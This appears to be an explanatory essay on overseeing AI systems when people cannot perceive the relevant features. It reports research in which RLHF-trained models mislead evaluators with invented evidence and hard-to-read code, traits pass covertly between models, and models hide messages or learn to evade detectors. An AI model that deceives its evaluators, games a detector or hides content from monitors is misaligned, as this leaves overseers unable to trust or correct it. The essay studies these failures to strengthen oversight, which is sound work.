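Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a more general difficulty called the informed oversight problem. In one of his examples, an overseer wants to train an AI to create original art but cannot tell original art from plagiarism. The overseer can see whether a picture is good, but inspecting it may not reveal whether the model copied it from an obscure painting, because that depends on how the model made it.

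Suppose a judge gives 9 to a copy of an admired painting if it doesn't recognise the copy, 0 if it does, and 7 to the model's best original work. If the judge recognises a share q of copies, copies score 9(1 − q) on average. When q is below 2/9, or about 22%, this average is higher than 7, so training on the scores will favour plagiarism even though the judge penalises every copy it recognises.

A more intelligent judge may not solve the problem. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a short wiki article, gives an example with a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. The maker solves the puzzle and hands in part of its solution, so it already has a way to complete the grid. The judge should reward only partial grids that can be completed. It may be better at Sudoku than the maker, but its own solutions mostly don't match the grid, so it cannot tell whether a completion exists.

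In another of jessicat's examples, which is close to the CycleGAN case, the judge wants cat pictures without hidden messages but cannot tell which pictures contain them. It has to give both kinds the same score, so it either rewards pictures with messages or fails to reward pictures without them. For the reward to work, the judge's estimate of an output's value must be at least as good as any estimate the maker could form.

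One proposed remedy is to show the judge how the model arrived at its output. For art, a reliable record of the paintings that influenced a picture would help a lot. But the judge would then have to understand the model's inner workings, which is hard. A judge could also refuse to reward anything it does not understand. This is safer, but the judge would reject outputs that work well for reasons that are hard to discover, and it often cannot know which consequences of an output it has overlooked.

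### Training on human approval

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to tune language models on people's ratings. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing.

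One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. For the question task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgements of similar arguments. In a pilot study for the programming task, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, although each problem had an average of 34 tests.

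People then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes per answer, and the 10 who judged programs had ten minutes per program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
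| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before, so carelessness does not explain their mistakes. They were limited by time and attention, not by their senses.

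The results for the questions are much weaker evidence than they first appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the passages. Neither the model nor its automatic judge could tell which answer was right, so persuasiveness was almost the only thing left to reward. The original paper did not mention this. Its first author told Chandna, Fluri and Carroll that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either.

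Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using complete passages, a newer model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though that pattern did not return. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the model in the other two settings. In the programming setting, they found that the experiment's code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

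In the original experiment, human evaluators who had the passages in front of them approved more wrong answers after the model had trained against a judge that could not check the answers. The experiment does not show how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to do so.

A milder effect does not require persuasion. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training on human feedback concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper makes this argument about AI systems that do safety research and does not measure the effect, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

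Suppose a model makes 100 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Suppose also that each round of training removes the mistakes they catch.

| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Total | Caught by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| After one round | 10 | 90 | 100 | 18 |
| After two rounds | 1 | 81 | 82 | 9 |

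The model has improved, but by less than the reviewers would think. The number of mistakes they see has fallen by 91%, while the actual number has fallen by 59%, and they now catch only about one mistake in nine. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make kinds of mistakes that people don't expect, and that systems with the same training may share them. In many fields, later experiments would reveal such mistakes, but the researchers worry that a wrong conclusion about whether a powerful system is safe could cause harm before anyone discovers the error.

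### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. They may first have people or programs remove anything objectionable from the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that the student can pick up the teacher's traits even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. They call this subliminal learning.

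In the main experiment, a teacher model instructed to love owls continued sequences of numbers. A student, which began as the same model without the instruction, was then trained only on the replies that contained nothing but numbers and punctuation. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

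More worrying traits also passed to students. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure computer code, which was known to make models behave badly in general. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's number sequences, but about 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still harmful or hostile, roughly ten times the rate in control students. When students learned from correct solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for controls.

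The student normally acquired the teacher's trait only if both started from the same model. The only exceptions were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other and reportedly share a starting point. Putting the number sequences in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, had no effect. So the sequences do not contain a message about owls that a reader, even the same model, could pick up just by reading them.

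Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains part of this. Write Δ_T for the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. Write J for the table of how much each output responds to each weight, on whatever data the student trains on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about J Δ_T. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

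Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the data are about. The theorem does not determine how far the student moves, and it covers only one small step, whereas real training takes many steps on sampled text. It does explain why a shared starting point matters, since the direction Δ_T has no particular meaning for a student with different starting weights.

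Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute by keeping a model's weights fixed and learning a small correction to them. In the paper's tests, the effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but in only 13% without that instruction.

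However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect after training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. So the effect does not require LoRA, although LoRA may make it stronger or more common in larger models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo also found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, but it was much weaker. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, which has a different design, 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. Such a small effect is easy to miss, which may be why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models for three animals, with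 either model as the teacher.

Some of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo generated new sequences that matched only these frequencies, and they retained 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A program could count the frequencies, but its user would still need to know which differences mattered and what trait they would produce.

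The first experiments mostly used simple traits such as favourite animals, a limitation that Cloud and colleagues acknowledged, according to Nature Asia. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex traits, again with teachers and students that began as the same model. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after it trained on unrelated answers from a teacher that scored 95%. After training only on numbers, another student answered in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's name. In a chess environment where the only way to win was to cheat, students of a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. The students never matched their teachers, and some of these results required training on the teacher's probabilities for each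 possible word, which contain more information than the words alone.

The effect can also cross from text to images. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) used students trained on numbers to interpret the prompts for an image generator. With a student whose teacher loved cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Students of a teacher that hated cats also produced more of them, so the teachers mainly passed on the topic. Colours and art styles hardly changed.

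Amjith and colleagues could identify the trait of nearly every student by examining how training had changed its weights, including traits that never appeared in the pictures. Reading the training data had revealed nothing, so an overseer who can inspect the model has an advantage over one who sees only the data. However, the researchers were testing for a trait they had planted, and an overseer would usually have no list of possible traits to check for.

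### Measuring hidden content by its usefulness

People usually look for hidden messages by comparing suspicious text with innocent text. This fails when they have no reliable sample of innocent text, or when the two look the same statistically. For instance, a good enough watermark leaves no difference that anyone could find without the key.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, instead measure what a message allows different readers to do. They define its usable information for a group of readers as the improvement in their best possible performance on some task:

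I = (best score with the message) − (best score without it)

They then compare a receiver, who can decode any hidden content, with a sentinel, who has similar abilities but doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each answer 40% of a set of questions correctly on their own. After reading another model's notes, the receiver answers 80% correctly and the sentinel 50%. The notes raise the receiver's score by 40 points and the sentinel's by 10, a gap of 30 points. Dividing that gap by the receiver's 40-point gain gives 0.75, which means the sentinel cannot use three quarters of the notes' useful content.

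The standard measure of information, by contrast, doesn't account for how hard a message is to use. Encrypting a document removes none of its information by that measure but makes it nearly useless to anyone without the key. The new measure fits the CycleGAN case well. G is the receiver, and the sentinel could be a similar network that has learned to turn only real maps into photographs. G can use one of F's maps to put the dots back on the roof, but the sentinel can't.

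In controlled experiments, Anwar and colleagues found that the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor. The measure depends heavily on the choice of sentinel and task. If the sentinel is a weaker model, the gap will partly reflect that weakness, and ordinary notes may appear to contain hidden content. If the hidden content is irrelevant to the task, the gap will be zero no matter how much is hidden, so an overseer needs to guess what the content is for.

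The measure is meant partly for monitoring the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against an overseer led models to communicate with each other covertly, even though they were not explicitly told to hide anything.

### When a detector becomes part of the reward

If people miss hidden signals and subtle mistakes, an obvious response is to penalise the model whenever a detector finds them. The model then learns to avoid setting off the detector, which may or may not remove the fault.

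Adversarial training shows both possibilities. In a GAN, the discriminator estimates the probability that an item x is real. If half the items it sees are real, its best possible estimate is

D(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

where P and Q are the probabilities that a real source and the generator produce x. The generator improves its reward by producing more of the items for which D is high. This raises Q for those items and lowers the best estimate for them, so the discriminator has to adjust. In theory, the process ends only when Q equals P everywhere. Then D is ½ for every item, and no detector can do better than chance.

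That outcome is good if the aim was realism. It is bad if the overseer wanted to know where pictures came from, because training has removed the evidence. It also falls short if the aim was truth, because a perfect imitation of human writing would include human mistakes.

In practice, the process ends well before that point. A detector also has limited perception, so the inequality for limited observers applies to it, and it does not penalise any fault it cannot measure. The problem is worse when developers train the detector once and then leave it unchanged, because the generator only has to produce outputs that this detector scores well, rather than match the real distribution. Detectors often depend on features that a tiny change can reverse, so a very small change in the output may improve the score without changing the fault.

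A fall in the share of answers that a detector flags doesn't show whether training has made the model more honest or better at evading the detector. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are misleading, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of honest answers, which comes to 22% of all answers. After the model is trained against the detector, the flag rate falls to 5%. The model may have become completely honest, in which case the remaining flags are false alarms. But the flag rate would also be 5% if 10% of the model's answers were still misleading, in ways that the detector flags no more often than honest answers.

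### Keeping some detectors out of training

A second detector that played no part in training can separate the two cases, and can be more useful for this than a much better detector that the model was trained against. Suppose the second detector flags 60% of the remaining misleading answers and 5% of honest ones. Among 1,000 answers, it would flag about 50 if all were honest and about 105 if 10% were misleading. That difference would be obvious, since chance would typically move the first figure by only about 7.

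The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues can illustrate this, though it was not designed to. The reward used only two easy tests from each problem's full set, and the full set showed that the programs had not become more correct. The human evaluators had no part in training either, but they were misled because they wrote the same kind of simple tests that the reward had imitated. A check that is kept out of training must therefore also differ from the checks used in training, or the model may satisfy both at once.

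A different kind of check can also fail. Wen and colleagues tried to detect faulty programs from a model's internal activity, but on a model trained with RLHF their detector did little better than guessing. A similar detector had recognised faulty programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

The main drawback of keeping a detector out of training is that the model cannot learn from it. When Wen and colleagues trained models on full correctness instead of the imperfect rewards, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less when they were wrong. A developer who keeps the best detector out of training may therefore see the model's faults more clearly but end up with a worse model.

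Developers who have many equally good checks can use some in training and hold out the rest. With 34 tests for a program, for example, they might use 24 in the reward and hold out 10. Detectors of invisible features are harder to divide this way because there are fewer of them and several may respond to the same property, like the text detectors that wrongly flagged the same essays.

A held-out detector also loses value with use. If developers compare ten equally good versions of a model and release the one that scores best, they are selecting partly for luck. When chance moves each score by about 2 points, the winner will look about 3 points better than it is, on average. Still, this kind of selection leaks information from the detector much more slowly than training against it would. A yes-or-no release decision conveys at most one bit, while training uses a reward for every output, perhaps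 millions of times.

When a held-out detector raises an alarm, developers can train the model to avoid the alarm, but the detector then becomes part of the reward and they need a new held-out one. They can instead look for the cause. In the question-answering experiment, part of the cause was that the model and its judge had almost no access to the passages. When Chandna and colleagues restored the passages without changing how the reward treated misleading arguments, the model learned to find the right answer much more often.

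## When should an overseer rely on features people cannot see?

An overseer who cannot check a flag by looking or listening still has to decide whether to act on it. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, H the harm that acting on a correct flag prevents, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting makes sense when

p · H > (1 − p) · C

which is the same as p > C / (C + H). The rule is the same for visible and invisible evidence. Visibility matters because people can check what they can see, which makes it easier to estimate p and to correct a false alarm before it does much damage.

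### One flag, three uses

The detector in the earlier example flags 95% of generated items and 2% of real ones. Its flags are correct 32% of the time when 1% of items are generated, and 71% of the time when 5% are.

A newspaper might use this detector to choose which pictures to check. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of an editor's time. If publishing a fake would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the editor should check a picture whenever p, the probability that it is fake, is above 1/21, or about 5%. Nearly any flag from this detector is therefore worth following up. But an editor who then clears every picture that looks normal loses the benefit of a detector that uses features people cannot see. The editor's time is better spent finding the photographer or the original file.

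A school might use the same detector to punish students. If punishing an honest student is ten times as bad as missing a dishonest one, punishment is justified only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. The detector's p is well below that, and would exceed 91% only if more than about 17% of the essays were generated.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the rule as a cut-off on the strength of the evidence. If π is the share of items that are generated, the overseer should act when

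P(flag | generated) / P(flag | real) > (1 − π)/π · C/H

For this detector the left side is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. If 1% of items are generated, the newspaper needs a ratio of about 5 and the school needs 990. People are bad at finding such cut-offs by intuition. Meyer and Kuchar cite many experiments in which people moved their cut-offs too little when the costs or the proportion of signals changed.

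Rewarding a model in training differs from both cases because acting on the flags changes p. In the earlier example of a model trained against a detector, 20% of its answers were misleading at the start, and 82% of the flags were right. In the worse of the two possible outcomes, 10% of the answers were still misleading after training, but the detector flagged them no more often than honest ones, so only 10% of the flags were right. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, p has to be above 50%. The flags would meet that threshold before training but not afterwards, and the developer could not tell this from the flags alone.

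### What a second observer adds

An overseer who doubts a detector might ask a person for a second opinion. Signal detection theory gives the most that this can add. Let x be the person's evidence and y the machine's, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. On average, x is higher by d₁ for generated items than for real ones, and y is higher by d₂. If the overseer adds them with weights a and b, the averages of the total for generated and real items differ by a·d₁ + b·d₂. When the two observers' errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(a² + b²), so the combined sensitivity is

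d' = (a·d₁ + b·d₂) / √(a² + b²)

This is largest when each weight is proportional to that observer's own sensitivity, which gives

d' = √(d₁² + d₂²)

A person with a d' of 0.5 and a machine with a d' of 1.5 can therefore reach a combined d' of √(0.25 + 2.25), or 1.58. On a balanced set, that raises accuracy from 77.3% for the machine alone to 78.5%. Two independent observers who each have a d' of 1.5 would reach 2.12 and be right about 86% of the time.

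The weaker observer's contribution is small and easily lost. The third row of the table uses Meyer and Kuchar's approximation for a person who sees only whether the machine raised an alarm, not how strong its evidence was.

| Person (0.5) and machine (1.5) | Combined d' | Accuracy on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 1.50 | 77.3% |
| Full evidence from both, best weights | 1.58 | 78.5% |
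| Person sees only the machine's yes or no | 1.51 | 77.5% |
| Full evidence from both, equal weights | 1.41 | 76.0% |

If the overseer trusts both equally, the result is worse than the machine's answer alone.

The independence assumption also matters. If the two observers' errors have a correlation of r, the best combined sensitivity is

d' = √((d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²))

Suppose that the person perceives the same trace as the machine, only less clearly. The person's evidence is then a third of the machine's plus some noise, so r is 1/3, and the combined d' is exactly 1.5, the same as the machine's alone. Real cases probably fall in between. When Nebioglu and colleagues removed the background trace from edited photographs, both people and detectors lost accuracy, so some of their evidence had been shared.

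Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, make the stronger claim that once errors are correlated beyond a certain threshold, no rule for combining two observers' answers and confidence can beat the better observer. Their threshold is doubtful, because they start from the same bell-curve model, in which two equally sensitive observers gain something at any correlation below 1. The gain does shrink as the correlation rises. For two observers who each have a d' of 1.5, the combined d' is 2.12 if their errors are uncorrelated and 1.58 if the correlation is 0.8.

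A second observer is therefore most useful when it is about as sensitive as the first and relies on different evidence. People and machines once met both conditions for deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced someone's face. *Deepfake detection* (2020) found that two algorithms did poorly on videos that people found very easy to recognise. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) describes an experiment in which people were right 66% of the time and the best available program 65%. People were right 73% of the time when they could revise their answers after seeing the program's estimate. The formula predicts about 71% for independent observers with those accuracies, so the people and the program probably relied on very different evidence.

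Those videos had flaws that people could see. When the only evidence of where a picture came from is an invisible trace, people can add very little about its origin, but they can add more about what it means. According to *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people sometimes do better than detection models on videos of celebrities, social interactions and people from a familiar culture, where they can draw on their knowledge of the world.

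*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examined comments in a Reddit forum where people discuss whether pictures and videos are real. Commenters who concluded that an item was real cited knowledge of its source in 5.8% of comments and knowledge of its subject in 7.0%, compared with 2.4% and 2.9% among those who concluded that it was AI-made. The counts do not show who was right, but they suggest that such knowledge can help correct a detector's false alarms, for example when someone recognises a building or finds the photographer's other pictures of the same event.

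### People working with machine advice

In practice, people usually see the machine's answer first and then make the decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone by 0.23.

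The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them improved on both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people advised by the AI 69%. People had almost nothing to add in this case, since by the formula for independent observers, even ideal pooling would have raised the AI's accuracy only to about 73.4%.

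*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies. AI agents searched for and read the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples of the work. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the task. This finding is exploratory because the studies differed in many other ways, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. For example, an overseer could have the machine estimate where a picture came from and ask people whether its caption is true.

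Part of the loss comes from the order of events. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. In simulations with data from ten sets of cases, including skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines, this procedure did better than advice on every set, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

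Most of the improvement comes from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people advised by it adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while the second person independently reached that answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, compared with 13% for those in which it was wrong, so using the second person to break ties produces a net gain of about 0.21 × 37 − 0.13 × 33, or 3.5 percentage points.

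This procedure is a poor fit for truly invisible features, because it needs people who can do the task. Suppose that an AI is right 90% of the time and both people are guessing. The procedure gives the right answer when at least two of the three are right, which happens

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 70%

of the time. Berger and colleagues found the same weakness in their data. When the AI also explained its answers, their procedure did worse than advice in only three of 16 comparisons, and all three involved hotel reviews that people on their own judged correctly 51.1% of the time.

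Letting people overrule a detector can make its judgments less accurate. In *How humans impair automated deception detection performance*, a program that judged whether statements were truthful was right 69% of the time. When people could overrule it, accuracy fell to chance. Limiting how far they could adjust its answer prevented this drop but did not improve accuracy.

People often combine their own evidence with a machine's badly, even when their own evidence is useful. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people whether a picture of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from a program that was right 93% of the time. Of seven strategies for combining two opinions, the two least efficient came closest to matching people's results. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that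 people use an aid almost perfectly when it is barely better than chance, but make less efficient use of it as it becomes more reliable. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found similar inefficiency when people had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person.

People can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Casu, Guarnera and Zangara looked for this bias in *A (Mid)Journey Through Reality*, a study in which 746 people judged whether pictures were real or generated, in five versions of an experiment. Accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 55.5%. Participants often changed their answers after seeing an algorithm's suggestion, and the researchers' laboratory, IPLAB, reports that they frequently did so when the suggestion was wrong. Men were more easily swayed than women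 in all five versions.

Following the algorithm may have been reasonable, because someone who is guessing does better by adopting any suggestion that is right more than half the time. But such a person cannot recognise the wrong suggestions. *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI* suggests that people go by a picture's appearance instead. After 292 participants saw a detection tool's correct verdict on a picture, how far they relied on it depended on how realistic the picture looked. Realism is a poor guide to whether a detector has correctly found an invisible trace in a picture.

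Casu and colleagues also report "impostor bias", a general suspicion of pictures that comes from knowing what AI can do. They found that people doubted generated pictures more than real ones, but this is weak evidence because anyone slightly able to tell the two apart would do the same. General suspicion should also make people doubt real pictures. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, however, 70% of one group claimed such a suspicion, yet the group's answers leaned towards "real".

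When a decision can hurt someone, it also matters who is to blame for a mistake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a machine without checking readily available contrary evidence from people who know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. It associates the first failure with negligence and regards the second as transferring too much trust to the machine. A teacher who punishes a student because of a detector's score fits the first description if the teacher never asked to see the student's drafts, and the second if the teacher had seen the drafts and they were convincing.

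### Making the invisible visible

Software can sometimes present an imperceptible feature in a form that people can judge for themselves. The overseer then does not have to choose between trusting an instrument and ignoring it.

Amplification is the simplest way to make such features visible to people. Chu and colleagues used it to find the hidden signal in CycleGAN's maps, but it helps only viewers who know what an amplified real picture looks like.

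*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) introduced a tool that colours each word in a text by its rank in a language model's list of likely next words. The ten most likely words are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red and all others purple. In the paper's samples, people used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machines did, so the human writing had more red and purple.

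Thirty-five students judged five texts without the tool's colours, then had a short tutorial and judged five more with them. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. The coloured texts always came second, so practice and the tutorial may account for part of the gain. Three of every five texts were machine-made, so a student who answered "fake" every time would have scored 60%, above the unaided average.

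Besides raising the score, the colours led students to notice things a reader can check without the tool, such as a generated story that kept repeating the name Pérez and never used "he". But the colours are reliable only if the generator tends to choose likely words. GPT-OSS-20B did not in the tests by Tang and colleagues, so a reader who trusted the colours could mistake its text for human writing and human writing for machine text.

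Overseers can train the viewer instead of changing the picture. Most programmes teach people to look for flaws. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people a five-minute lesson on errors such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth. Without the lesson, people caught 30% to 31% of generated faces, and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, caught 41%. In new groups that had the lesson, the figures were 51% and 64%, according to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*. However, people may catch more fakes simply because they have become more suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a study with 184 participants, training raised accuracy by 3.69 points but made people worse at recognising real faces as real.

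Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, instead had participants rate faces labelled as human or AI on six qualities for about half an hour. Generators tend to produce faces close to an average, which affects symmetry, proportion, attractiveness, distinctiveness, memorability and expressiveness, according to ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*. Nobody told participants how to use the ratings, but all 45 then did better on new faces, which produced the near doubling of accuracy that Macdonald reported. A control group that took the test twice without training showed that practice did not explain the gain, and an online replication also succeeded.

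Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at around 50% or lower. ANU explains that untrained people often take symmetry and attractiveness as signs of a real person. Some participants may therefore have been sensitive to the difference before training but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who is right 35% of the time on a balanced set would be right 65% of the time by reversing every answer. This is encouraging for training, but judging faces by their regularity could mislead people again if a new generator made less regular faces. The study used faces from StyleGAN, an older type of generator, and the researchers do not yet know whether the skill carries over to other generators or how long it lasts.

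Each of these methods suits a different reason for missing a feature.

| Why people miss it | What helps | What people still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The senses cannot pick it up, or something masks it | An instrument, perhaps with a chart of its measurements | The measurements |
| It is too faint on an ordinary screen | Amplification | That the software added nothing of its own |
| It is spread over many words or items | Counting and highlighting | The counts, or the model behind the colours |
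| They have not learned to look for it | Training | That new generators still show it |

In the first row's case, an overseer depends most on the instrument. A chart of a picture's spectrum may show bright spots that anyone can see, but the viewer cannot compare them with anything visible in the picture.

### Five conditions for relying on a flag

When people cannot check a feature themselves, they must rely on other safeguards. Five of these are directly relevant to the decision rule because they either make p easier to estimate or lower C.

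The first is that the overseer knows what causes the feature. An overseer who knows that a detector responds to traces left by an autoencoder can predict that it will flag a genuine photograph with one retouched corner. Nobody can predict which change of scanner or hospital would stop a network from identifying race from X-rays, because nobody knows what the network is detecting.

Second, the overseer needs error rates measured on enough items that have gone through the same compression, resizing and editing as the one in question. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate still has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 300 real items, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A perfect record on 300 real items therefore cannot rule out a 1% rate, which would make about half of the accusations wrong when 1% of items are generated. The supplier should also report error rates separately for groups that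 the detector might treat differently, such as people writing in a second language.

A separate check can make up for a weak flag. When 1% of the essays in a school are generated, a flag from the detector described above is right 32% of the time, or odds of about 0.48 to 1. Suppose a teacher then asks the student to explain the essay, and students who did not write their essays fail this test six times as often as those who did. A failure multiplies the odds by six, to 2.9 to 1, or 74%. This multiplication is valid only if the two tests are independent. A second detector that responds to the same predictable wording may leave the odds almost unchanged.

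The detector must also have played no part in training the generator, for the reasons discussed under held-out detectors. The same caution applies to tools that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team said in December 2026 that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The last condition is a right of appeal, which reduces the harm of a false alarm. In the school example, a wrongful punishment does 10 units of harm and a missed case does 1. If an appeal corrects 80% of wrongful punishments, and each corrected one still does 1 unit of harm through worry and lost time, the average harm of a wrongful punishment falls to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8. The required p then falls from 91% to 74%. With these invented numbers, a flag together with a failed explanation is just enough to act on, but the flag alone is still far from enough. In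 practice, an appeal would also let off some students who had cheated, which raises the required p again.

An appeal helps only if it can bring in new evidence. A student cannot contest a detector's finding that an essay contains too many likely words, but can produce notes, earlier drafts or a witness. If the person hearing the appeal just runs the same detector again, the result will be the same. Rules that merely require human involvement have the same weakness. Berger and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses, but a person with only the detector's score to go on can only approve it or guess.

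The newspaper needs much less than the school because rough error rates are enough for choosing which pictures to examine, and the examination is the separate check. When a model is being trained, nobody can appeal, but developers can do something similar by regularly examining a random sample of outputs much more thoroughly than they do when computing the reward.

### Acting without the conditions, or never acting

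An overseer is sometimes right to act on a flag that meets none of these conditions. Suppose a bank's software warns, without explanation, that the voice of a caller asking to transfer £10,000 is synthetic. Holding the payment while someone calls the customer back might cost £50 in staff time and annoyance. The bank should hold it if p, the probability that the call is fraudulent, is above 50/10,050, or about 0.5%. It does not need to know what the software detected, and customers would lose money to fraud if it ignored such warnings until a proper study was done.

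Human judgement often fails to meet the same conditions. Few organisations measure their reviewers' error rates, and the portrait test by Kim and colleagues suggests that people are poor judges of which cues help them. An overseer who rejects a detector because no one knows why it works may hand the decision to a person who is less accurate and whose methods are just as obscure.

This argument is convincing where a false alarm does little harm and is easy to reverse. It is weaker when the same people keep getting the false alarms. For example, a customer whose telephone service cleans up noisy calls by resynthesising the voice might face a delay with every payment, and the bank would not discover this unless it measured the error rates after all.

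The case for never relying on invisible features is about fairness as much as accuracy. Someone accused because of a smudged signature can look at the signature and dispute it. If the evidence is a pattern in pixel values, the accused, the accuser and the judge all have to trust whoever made the detector, because none of them can examine it. Even if p is raised to 99%, the one person in a hundred whom the detector accuses wrongly still can't examine the evidence. The findings on automation bias add to the worry, since people may treat a flag that is officially advice as the verdict.

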